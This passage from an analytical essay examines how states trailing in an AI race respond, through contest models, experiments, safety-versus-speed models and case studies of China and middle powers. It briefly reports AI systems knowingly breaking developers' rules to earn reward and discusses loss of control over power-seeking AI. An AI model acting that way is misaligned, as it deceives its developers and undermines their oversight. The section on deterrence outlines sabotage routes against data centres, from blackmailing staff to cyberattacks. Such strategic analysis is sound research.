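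Their criticism is much less damaging to the claim that a larger L raises effort, because that claim depends on the size of the stakes and would hold even if the two sides were equally strong.

Studies of sport are inconclusive too. Drugov and Ryvkin cite some in which golfers and chess players did worse when a star was competing, and others in which sprinters and swimmers did better.

### How people compete in the laboratory

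March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested the discouragement effect on 192 people at the Technical University of Munich. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired the players at random and gave each 600 points to keep or spend on lottery tickets. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in the last ten. In some sessions, everyone got one ticket per point. In the others, one player in each pair got two tickets per point, and everyone took a turn in both roles. Players knew both rates, and a point was worth one euro cent in the rounds that counted for payment.

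In theory, both players should spend about 11 per cent less when they are unequal. March and Sahm looked at the later rounds, after people had had time to learn the game.

| | Prize 200: theory | Prize 200: actual | Prize 1,000: theory | Prize 1,000: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against an equal | 50 | 60.3 | 250 | 260.3 |
| Weak player against a strong one | 44.4 | 54.0 | 222.2 | 191.2 |
| Strong player against a weak one | 44.4 | 58.7 | 222.2 | 259.0 |

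People spent less against a stronger opponent but hardly changed their spending against a weaker one. For the large prize, weak players spent 26.5 per cent less than people who faced an equal. For the small prize they spent about 10 per cent less, but this difference was statistically significant only after March and Sahm controlled for players' other characteristics. March and Sahm suggest that strong players kept spending because favourites feel they deserve to win and would be especially disappointed to lose.

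Raising the prize fivefold made weak players spend 3.5 times as much, a smaller increase than the theory predicts. The weak players became less discouraged with practice. In the first three rounds with the large prize, they spent 36 per cent less than players who faced an equal opponent, and in the last three rounds only 10 per cent less. A state gets no practice rounds, so the 36 per cent figure may be the better guide, although a government has more time and advice than a student in a laboratory.

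Nobody in this experiment paid a penalty for losing. In the formulas, V and L add up, so a prize of 100 with a penalty of 100 should produce the same effort as a prize of 200 with no penalty, but people may respond to them differently. In *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last*, Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues (2015) ran contests among groups of three and six people of equal ability. In some contests the best performer got a bonus, and in others the worst got less than everyone else. The researchers set the payments so that, in theory, both kinds of contest would produce the same effort. When there was only a prize for coming first, many people made very little effort. A penalty for coming last nearly eliminated such low efforts, but it also discouraged very high ones. This suggests that fear of losing may keep a laggard from slacking off without making it try extremely hard to win.

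### Races with more than one stage

A state can also change its effort as the race goes on. In *Racing to Ruin*, a paper on competition to develop dangerous technology, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the idea that laggards get discouraged to 1980s models in which companies watch and respond to each other's progress. Some of those models also let a laggard leap ahead of the leader.

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize in a best-of-three series of battles, and each battle is an all-pay auction, in which both sides forfeit what they bid. The loser of the first battle can do no better in the second than draw level. The deciding battle would then be so fierce that each side would spend, on average, as much as its chance of the prize was worth. Drawing level is therefore worth nothing, so the laggard gives up after one defeat.

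*From Custer to Thermopylae* (Gelder, 2014) shows that a laggard facing a penalty for losing will make a "last stand", as long as it cares less about losses that come later. Each battle it wins delays the penalty. If a loss next year matters 10 per cent less than a loss today, delaying a loss of 100 by a year is worth 10, even to a laggard that expects to lose in the end. Gelder finds that close races are common when the penalty is large compared with the prize, and landslides are common when the prize is relatively large.

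A government that believes losing would end its independence would have reason to make a last stand, keeping its laboratories going for a few more years even if it could not hope to win the race. Gelder and Kovenock (2017), in *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, tested such races in laboratory experiments with and without a penalty for losing. Whether people made last stands or surrendered depended partly on the penalty, but the most common behaviour was to escalate.

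Laggards may also gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe progress and faster but riskier progress. Those who fell behind tended to take more risks, but this comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs testing again.

### What the models leave out

In most contest models the leader's effort only hurts the laggard, but in AI it also helps, because the laggard can copy what the leader does. If most of a laggard's progress comes from copying, as Gan's calculation suggests it might, the laggard could cut its own research sharply and still be only a few months behind. Lower research spending would then be weak evidence that it had given up.

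The models also treat a state as one decision-maker. But companies do much of the spending, and they care more about their own profits than about the national loss. Moonshot or Alibaba might keep building AI models long after Beijing had decided that China could not win, because customers were still buying them. Conversely, a government that feared losing might fail to persuade its companies to spend enough.

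The simplest models also assume that both sides know exactly how far apart they are. American laboratories have stronger AI systems than the ones they sell, so China cannot be sure how large their lead is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies whose internal progress becomes visible to others only after a delay, which lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In the all-pay auction above, a laggard with stakes of 100 would compete if it thought the head start was 80, even if the true head start was 120 and victory was out of reach. A leader that wanted its rival to quit would have to reveal how far ahead it was, and the rival might think it was bluffing. *The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* finds that when a contestant is unsure of its rival's head start, the stronger side benefits from this uncertainty only under certain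 conditions.

The value of the prize may also depend on how the two sides fight for it. In an AI race, for example, the winner would gain less if the two states had wrecked the world's chip supply while competing. Betto and Thomas (2023) study contests, including wars and research races, in which effort changes what the winner gets. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, they find that a contestant with higher costs can end up better off than its rival.

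Finally, a state can sabotage its rival as well as choose its own level of effort. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has reason to sabotage the other. Adding decisive new weapons and the option of striking first makes the relationship even less stable. A laggard that has given up on catching up may decide that slowing the leader down is easier. If L is very large and no credible terms are on offer, a fall in the laggard's research spending could be a sign of danger for the leader.

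## How shared danger changes the laggard's choice

In the contests described in the last section, the prize was safe, so a laggard only had to decide how much to spend on trying to win it. But a state that wins the AI race might lose control of its AI, and the harm could reach every other country. Rendall and colleagues count this as the third danger of racing to superintelligence, after being overtaken and provoking a war, and think it could be the worst. They cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent of whom saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also point to AI systems that already knowingly break their developers' rules when doing so earns a reward.

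Such a disaster changes how much better first place is than second, even though it is not part of L. In the earlier example, a state at 100 would rise to 130 by winning safely or fall to 80 by losing safely. Suppose a disaster would leave everyone at 0.

| Chance of disaster if the state wins | Chance of disaster if its rival wins | Average result of winning | Average result of losing | Difference |
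|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 130 | 80 | 50 |
| 20% | 20% | 104 | 64 | 40 |
| 10% | 30% | 117 | 56 | 61 |
| 40% | 10% | 78 | 72 | 6 |

If a disaster is equally likely whoever wins, the difference between winning and losing shrinks, and even the winner ends up barely better off than today. The difference grows if the state believes it would be more careful than its rival, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long lead. Both governments could believe this about themselves. In the bottom row, the state can win only by rushing, as a laggard might have to, so winning is hardly better than losing.

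### Whether the winner is safe

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual assumptions behind racing are reasons not to race, because they imply that a race would raise the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. A state that cares most about survival might go to war before it let a rival gain such an advantage. An AI able to defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it, and a government that kept control could turn it on its own citizens.

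This is a good answer to people who expect the winner to dominate the world. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the race is mainly about sales, but that person has less reason to race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* compares the AI race to the race for the atomic bomb. The United States got the bomb first and gained great influence, but the arms race that followed led to the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of that crisis escalating to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

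Smaller accidents could also make first place less attractive. RAND's Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects them to become normal as companies connect AI agents to already complicated systems. He cites a survey of companies using AI in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Borrowing a distinction from Ding, he separates the sprint to advanced AI from the marathon that follows, in which a country's gain is the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

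In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower eventually overtakes the winner of the sprint. Suppose the winner's AI brings benefits of 100 a year and costs of 90. The runner-up starts three years later, with the same benefits and costs of 85.5. By then the winner has a net gain of 30 and adds 10 a year, but the runner-up adds 14.5 a year and overtakes it a little under seven years after starting. If the winner's costs were 50 and the runner-up's 47.5, overtaking would take 60 years.

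Managing accidents better can make up for a late start within a reasonable time only if accidents consume most of what AI produces. The leader must also leave the runner-up alone during those three years. Jackson's argument therefore answers the fear of relative decline, but not the expectation that the leader will use its head start to disarm everyone else.

### Sharing a disaster without a say in it

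If the winner loses control of its AI, the laggard shares the disaster despite having no say in the winner's precautions. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would release such a system is about 23 per cent. A state that dropped out would still face a chance of about 19 per cent from the other four.

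Jackson makes a similar point about states that never joined the race. In his worst scenario, they suffer from other countries' AI accidents and have no benefits to offset the damage. In the example above, suppose the winner's accidents did 10 a year in damage to the runner-up while it waited for the technology. The runner-up would then start 60 behind instead of 30 and need about 13 years to catch up.

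Shared danger gives a state a reason to want influence over the leader's precautions, but it does not have to win the race to get that influence. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing such a loss. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A laggard with good researchers could likewise find a safety method and give it to the leader.

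### Enmity

A laggard could also try to catch up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more competitors and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in developing AI.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the formulas for a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η (eta) is the level of enmity. Each state picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a state down in proportion to the level it picks. In the simplest version, both states know how far apart they are and the faster one always wins.

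Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety level is 0.8. If the leader wins, the laggard can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The laggard would therefore rather win than lose as long as its own safety level is above 0.4, and it is willing to cut its precautions to that level but no further. The leader knows this and cuts its own precautions just enough to stay ahead. If Δ is the leader's initial advantage in capability, and Δ is smaller than η, then

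leader's safety = Δ / η, laggard's safety = (1 − η)Δ / η.

If Δ is at least as large as η, the leader can take every precaution and still win. The table uses an initial advantage of 0.4.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |

The laggard always loses, but its willingness to take risks makes the leader take risks too. A closer race is more dangerous. With enmity at 0.8, cutting the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

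Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in this sense can be high, even without hatred, because two states are old rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing to anyone would be dangerous. They think the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also expect that even bitter enemies would cut few corners to build a slightly better fighter jet.

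### The capable but frustrated laggard

The laggard has no chance of winning that simple race, so the race cannot show when a gamble would be worthwhile. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which each state decides when to use a dangerous technology. States learn more about the technology over time, and a state that learns enough can use it without risk. A state that uses it earlier may win, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. A win is worth 0, a disaster −1, and a loss −*e*, where *e* is enmity and always less than 1.

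In a simpler case, a laggard that waits is sure to lose, and using the technology now has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Using it now would also give a capable laggard a 40 per cent chance of winning, but a weak one only a 5 per cent chance. The table shows how much each would expect to lose, compared with winning, if it used the technology now.

| Enmity (*e*) | Loss from waiting | Capable laggard's average loss from gambling | Weak laggard's average loss from gambling |
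|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.228 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.61 |

Only the capable laggard facing a hostile rival does better by gambling. The thresholds are different in the full model, where a laggard that waits may catch up, but Stafford and colleagues again find that hostility and the laggard's capability together decide whether it gambles. They compare this to a foot race, in which a runner far behind gives up, while one not so far behind may win by cutting across the field.

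If a reckless laggard catches up, the danger can fall, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a technology it understands better. In the simpler race, by contrast, a smaller gap was always more dangerous. The leader may also use its own technology early, hoping to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety methods can increase the overall danger. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, and the laggard avoids using its best technology if the chance of causing a disaster is at least about 17 per cent. If researchers lower that chance to 16 per cent, the laggard starts using the technology and the overall danger jumps. Sharing safety methods, as Rendall and colleagues want states to do, could therefore do harm if the methods reduce the risk only slightly, though a large reduction would help. Small improvements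 are more likely to help when enmity is high, because states are already taking the risk.

The model leaves out a government that considers losing as bad as a disaster. In the simple case above, such a government would gamble for any chance of winning, even 1 per cent. People who tell a capable laggard that losing would end its independence may therefore make it less careful.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

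Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would choose to pause. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, as before, and a disaster is worth −C. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A state that pauses avoids this danger but is less likely to win. Because it can still win, pausing in this model is more like careful development than stopping altogether.

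The choices can lead to four outcomes, depending on how far apart the states are and how much they fear a disaster. These include "Preemption", in which both race, and "Safe Harmony", in which both pause. In "Trust", each state will pause if the other does but will race if the other races, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma of this kind. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would do better by racing, whatever its rival did.

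Roussel and colleagues call the fourth outcome "Subversion". The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because the pause improves its chance of winning. Suppose the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both paused. The laggard can raise its chance from 10 to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. If W is 1 and C is 2, racing is worth 0.18 to the laggard and pausing only 0.10. The leader still prefers to pause, because pausing is worth 0.57 to it and racing only 0.47.

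A laggard that sees the leader pause will also pause if

C ≥ W*P*(1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

*P* is the leader's chance of winning if both pause, and *s* is a racing winner's chance of avoiding disaster, which is 85 per cent. Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. B measures how much racing helps and equals (1 − *s*) / σ, where σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the condition becomes C ≥ 5.18W*P* − 1. The table applies this and two similar formulas to the leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning.

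| W | C at which the leader pauses even if the laggard races | C at which the laggard pauses if the leader does | C at which the laggard pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 3.66 | 16.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 2.26 | 11.4 |
| 0.3 | Always pauses | 0.40 | 4.3 |

When W is 1, the laggard joins the pause only if it thinks a disaster would be at least 3.66 times as bad as a safe win would be good. When W is 0.3, that threshold falls to 0.40. A leader that wants a careful rival can therefore warn about disaster and also try to make losing less frightening, for example by promising to share the benefits of AI. Subversion occurs when C lies between the first two columns of thresholds. Reducing W also narrows this range, from 2.7 points to 0.4.

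A closer race makes Subversion impossible with these settings. If the leader's chance of winning is two in three and W is 1, both states race when C is below 2.45. The outcome is Trust when C is between 2.45 and 5.58, and both pause when C is higher. Subversion requires the leader to have at least a 79 per cent chance of winning, because a leader with a lower chance is not secure enough to pause while its rival races.

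More uncertainty also makes the laggard readier to pause, because giving up precautions then gives it less of an advantage. If σ doubles to 0.2 while the capability gap stays the same and W stays at 1, the laggard joins a pause at 1.64 instead of 3.66. Luck therefore gives the laggard a reason to compete more carefully, whereas in the lottery contest it gave a weak laggard a reason to keep competing.

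The model of Roussel and colleagues gives a different result from that of Stafford and colleagues for very weak laggards. Under its formula, a laggard with a 1 per cent chance of winning is harder to persuade than one with a 10 per cent chance, and joins a pause only if C is at least 4.13. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a laggard that will almost certainly lose will almost certainly not cause one, and it loses very little by racing. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a weak laggard's attempt can end in disaster even if it had almost no chance of success, which gives the laggard a reason to hold back.

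The second assumption seems more realistic for some military uses. A badly tested AI could start a war even if it weren't the best in the world. Rendall and colleagues mention that automating decisions about nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys did not ask about this choice. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller advantage, the laggard in the first row would need a C of 6.08 to join a pause. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are still limited, though growing concern about AI could widen them. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an explanation of the work for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether states meet those conditions today as a separate question.

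### Racing in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and immediately paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

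The company that got furthest won 100 points, and companies that tied split the prize. But a winner that had chosen Unsafe could lose everything it had earned. If it had chosen Unsafe in every round, the chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the player's group. The chance was half as large if it had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds.

In the 90 per cent group, someone who chose Unsafe for nine rounds against a Safe rival would earn about 122 points but keep them only one time in ten, for an average of 12. Two players who always chose Safe would get 59 each. People in this group still often chose Unsafe.

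Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. A planned test also found that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The group facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent, added later, behaved differently, but the paper is inconsistent about whether its members took more risks or fewer.

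The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same roughly doubled. The evidence that falling behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

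So the experiment is better evidence that competitors copy each other's recklessness than that laggards are reckless. It also left out shared danger, because an Unsafe winner could lose only its own earnings. A government might be more careful if an accident would harm its own people along with everyone else, or less careful if most of the harm would fall on other countries.

### Telling the laggard how far behind it is

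*Racing to the precipice* concluded that the danger grows as teams know more about each other, so a leader could not count on a rival becoming more careful if it knew the size of the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether this knowledge increases the danger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage in performance brings victory. They represent decisiveness by *m*. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance has a 65 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 6, and an 88 per cent chance if *m* is 20.

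Revealing the gap gives both states less reason to cut corners if they turn out to be far apart, since doing so would change little, but a strong reason if they turn out to be close. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, openness makes a disaster less likely on average when *m* is below about 6 and more likely when it is above. The values of σ used earlier, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to an *m* of 10 and 5, so a moderate difference in uncertainty could determine whether openness helps.

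Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

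Their example of openness between close competitors is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The Americans, who had underestimated the Soviet programme, then hurried their own. A launch in December failed, but they put a satellite into orbit in January 1958.

These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile race is mainly an example of greater effort, because building 1,000 missiles takes a great deal of money even if every one is safe.

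A leader that reveals a large lead in AI cannot assume that this will calm its rival. A laggard that saw no hope of winning might become more careful, but one that was capable, hostile and unable to catch up by ordinary means might take more risks, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues. Revealing a lead of only a few months would be even riskier if small advantages were decisive.

The danger is greater if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. In another version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both states' precautions affect everyone's safety. Suppose the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Each then chooses a safety level about 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered. Precautions still slow a state down just as much, but more of their benefit goes to its rival.

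### More effort or less caution

A laggard that refuses to give up may buy more chips and hire more researchers, or it may shorten its safety tests. The laggard itself bears most of the cost of extra chips and researchers. Shortening the tests can require little sacrifice from the laggard yet be disastrous for everyone. If a laboratory is six months behind and skips two months of testing, it can cut the gap between its next release and the leader's from six months to four without having made any better discoveries.

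Fear of losing can lead a laggard both to race harder and to take fewer precautions. In the lottery contest, doubling the stakes doubled each side's effort, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a larger W means that a laggard must fear disaster more before it will pause. But effort and corner-cutting can also move in opposite directions. A laggard with plenty of money could hire more safety researchers while it tried to catch up. If export controls kept a laggard from buying more chips, taking fewer precautions might be its only quick way to go faster.

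None of these models lets a state choose both how much to spend and how careful to be. Stafford and colleagues fix the pace of research and leave out the cost of effort, while the contests in the last section leave out disasters. The models therefore cannot predict how a frightened government would divide its response between spending and care. Outsiders would also notice a new data centre more easily than a shorter safety test, so they could mistake a more reckless laggard for one that had stopped trying.

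## What trailing states do besides racing or giving up

A state that has fallen behind in AI can stay close behind the leader, concentrate on using AI instead of inventing it, buy what it needs from the leader, bargain over how the leader will behave, or obstruct the leader's progress. Most do several of these at once. Their choices are some evidence of how much they think they would lose by coming second.

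| What the laggard does | What it risks | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a few months behind | Lacking the newest capabilities when they matter | A short lag does little harm |
| Concentrates on adoption | Weak research of its own | Power comes mainly from using AI, and good models stay available |
| Relies on the leader | Losing access | The leader is friendly, or an alternative costs too much |
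| Bargains | Broken promises | The leader still needs something from the laggard |
| Obstructs | Retaliation, possibly war | Losing would be terrible and nothing else would prevent it |

A state's choice reveals what it believes only if it had an alternative. Someone who takes the bus to work may like buses or may be unable to afford a car, and you could find out which by offering her a car.

### China's adoption drive and its own chips

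In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published targets for the AI+ Initiative. The plan calls for more than 70 per cent of the relevant market to be using AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no comparable date for overtaking American models.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin argues that Chinese companies are spreading "good enough" AI while American ones pursue AGI. China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, and developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Graylin estimates that the gap at the frontier is only two to three months, shorter than almost all the measured lags. If the true gap is longer, neglecting the frontier is riskier than he suggests.

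Graylin thinks China's cheap open-weight models came from competition between companies rather than from the same plan. Alibaba gave its models away to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to get developers to build on its products. If Graylin is right, the models are weak evidence of what Beijing believes, and the companies could stop publishing them for commercial reasons. Alibaba is already debating whether to protect its revenue instead. The government still uses Chinese AI for diplomacy. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

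Beijing has spent heavily on chips. In 2024 it launched the third round of its state chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, about a sixth as much. Private investment is larger, with Alibaba alone promising in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

All this fits two explanations. Beijing may think that second place at the frontier is tolerable, because a country can copy the best models within months and gain most of the benefit by using them widely. Or it may want first place badly but lack the chips to compete for it, and so settle for adoption. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supported the second explanation in 2024, when he complained that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

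In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Graylin reports that Beijing made companies ask permission to buy the chips and pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. A government that expected the race to end in ruin within a few years would presumably have bought as many H200s as it could. Almost a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

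Beijing turned down chips that would have eased its chip limits, so those limits were not the only reason for China's course, at least in 2026. The refusal suggests that Beijing fears permanent dependence on American suppliers more than a few extra months of lag. That preference makes sense if AI keeps improving steadily but not if an intelligence explosion is close, so Beijing probably does not expect one soon.

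Beijing's refusal of H200 chips may have set China back less than it seems, however, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such renting on 16 November 2026. If Beijing still discourages H200 purchases once its companies can no longer rent, the case that it finds second place tolerable will be much stronger. Quick approval of the purchases would instead show that chips were the constraint.

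Public statements from China are mixed evidence on whether Beijing is content with second place. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. He worried most that deepfakes and influence campaigns would damage social stability, and then about cyber threats, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. A country faces those dangers whether it is first or second. But Beijing has also treated foreign calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back, and Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up (Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Beijing would have less reason to resent a slowdown if it were entirely content with second place.

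### What middle powers have bought and built

China can turn down American chips because it makes its own, but the United Arab Emirates depends on them. In 2023 a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, but the country has since concentrated on hosting AI built by others. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an enormous data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, though the American government did not approve a large purchase of Nvidia chips by G42 itself until November.

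The Emirates made concessions to get American chips, including giving up another supplier, and then had to wait for a licence. They have kept a small hedge by also using Chinese AI. In September 2025, an Emirati university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open-weight models.

The European Union still wants to train its own models. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The American company xAI already had that many in a single data centre in 2024, so the plan would allow European laboratories to keep competing but not to catch up. In October 2025 the Commission added about €1 billion to encourage the use of AI. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, trains its own models, and ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in 2025.

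Britain relies mostly on American models and has specialised in testing them. Its AI Security Institute has enough skilled staff that American companies let it examine some models before release. The government therefore learns about these models early, although the companies could withdraw its access. It also plans to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

Depending on American models became visibly risky in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A foreign hospital or ministry that had built its work around the withdrawn models would have had to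 switch to another model or wait almost three weeks.

Suppose a country uses foreign AI for work worth 10 per cent of its output and loses access for three weeks. If that work stops completely, the country loses about 0.6 per cent of a year's output. If it can switch at once to an open-weight model that can do 70 per cent of the work, it loses less than 0.2 per cent. A backup is worth having even if it is well behind the frontier, provided the country has the chips to run it.

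None of these governments has shown that it thinks losing would do it little harm. A middle power with a 1 per cent chance of coming first would gain little on average by trying, even if losing meant ruin. Its spending on backups is a better guide to its fears than whether it races. The European Union is paying for its own computing and has its own developer, so it seems more worried about dependence than the Emirates do.

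### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A trailing state that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a concept modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that tries to build superintelligence gives its rivals reason to disable the project. If the state loses control of the AI, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them. Knowing that its rivals have this reason, the state should not begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers have recognised it.

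Rivals could begin by spying, then move to covert sabotage, for example by blackmailing an employee into tampering with the training data. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and finally bomb it. Defending a data centre is difficult. Building a huge one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

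One of several weaknesses in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a missile launch is obvious, while a bid for superintelligence could look like ordinary research in data centres that also serve customers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies can read researchers' messages and that states could demand inspections in return for holding back. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day report whether a site was building a dangerous model without revealing anything else about it, but they admit this is speculative.

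The leader might also advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research. People were still involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes in October 2026, but the share involving people could fall gradually. No government has announced whether it would attack if that share fell to 50 per cent, or only if it fell to 5 per cent.

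Sabotage may also bring only a short delay. A company can keep copies of its model weights in several places and rent other chips while it repairs the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want the delay to give states time and a reason to agree on inspections. That is plausible, but a trailing state would have to keep sabotaging successfully until they agreed.

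The worst danger is escalation, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state would be an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to explain in advance how they would respond to particular actions, develop better cyberattacks so they don't need missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. Cyberattacks are less provocative partly because the damage can look like an ordinary fault. But sabotage won't deter the leading state if it mistakes the damage for a fault, and it may retaliate if it discovers the cause.

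Whether a trailing state would carry out a threat of sabotage depends heavily on L, the amount it would lose by losing the race. Suppose a state is at 100 today and would rise to 130 by winning. Sabotage would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 40 per cent if it did not start a war, but a war would leave the state at 0.

| | Losing leaves the state at 80 | Losing leaves the state at 10 |
|---|---|---|
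| Average result without sabotage | 85 | 22 |
| Average result with sabotage, if there is no war | 100 | 58 |
| Highest chance of war worth accepting | 15% | 62% |

A state that expects a mild loss should attack only if war is unlikely, but one that expects ruin should attack even if war is more likely than not. MAIM therefore deters best when trailing states believe that losing would be ruinous, which is also when they are most likely to attack by mistake. They would have reason to attack early, before the leader could protect its data centres or retaliate with better weapons.

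Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not respond with nuclear weapons. In both cases, a stronger state was deciding whether to stop a weaker one. A trailing state that attacked the AI leader would usually be taking on a stronger opponent, so it would probably be less ready to attack than these cases suggest. Most middle powers could not even threaten such an attack.

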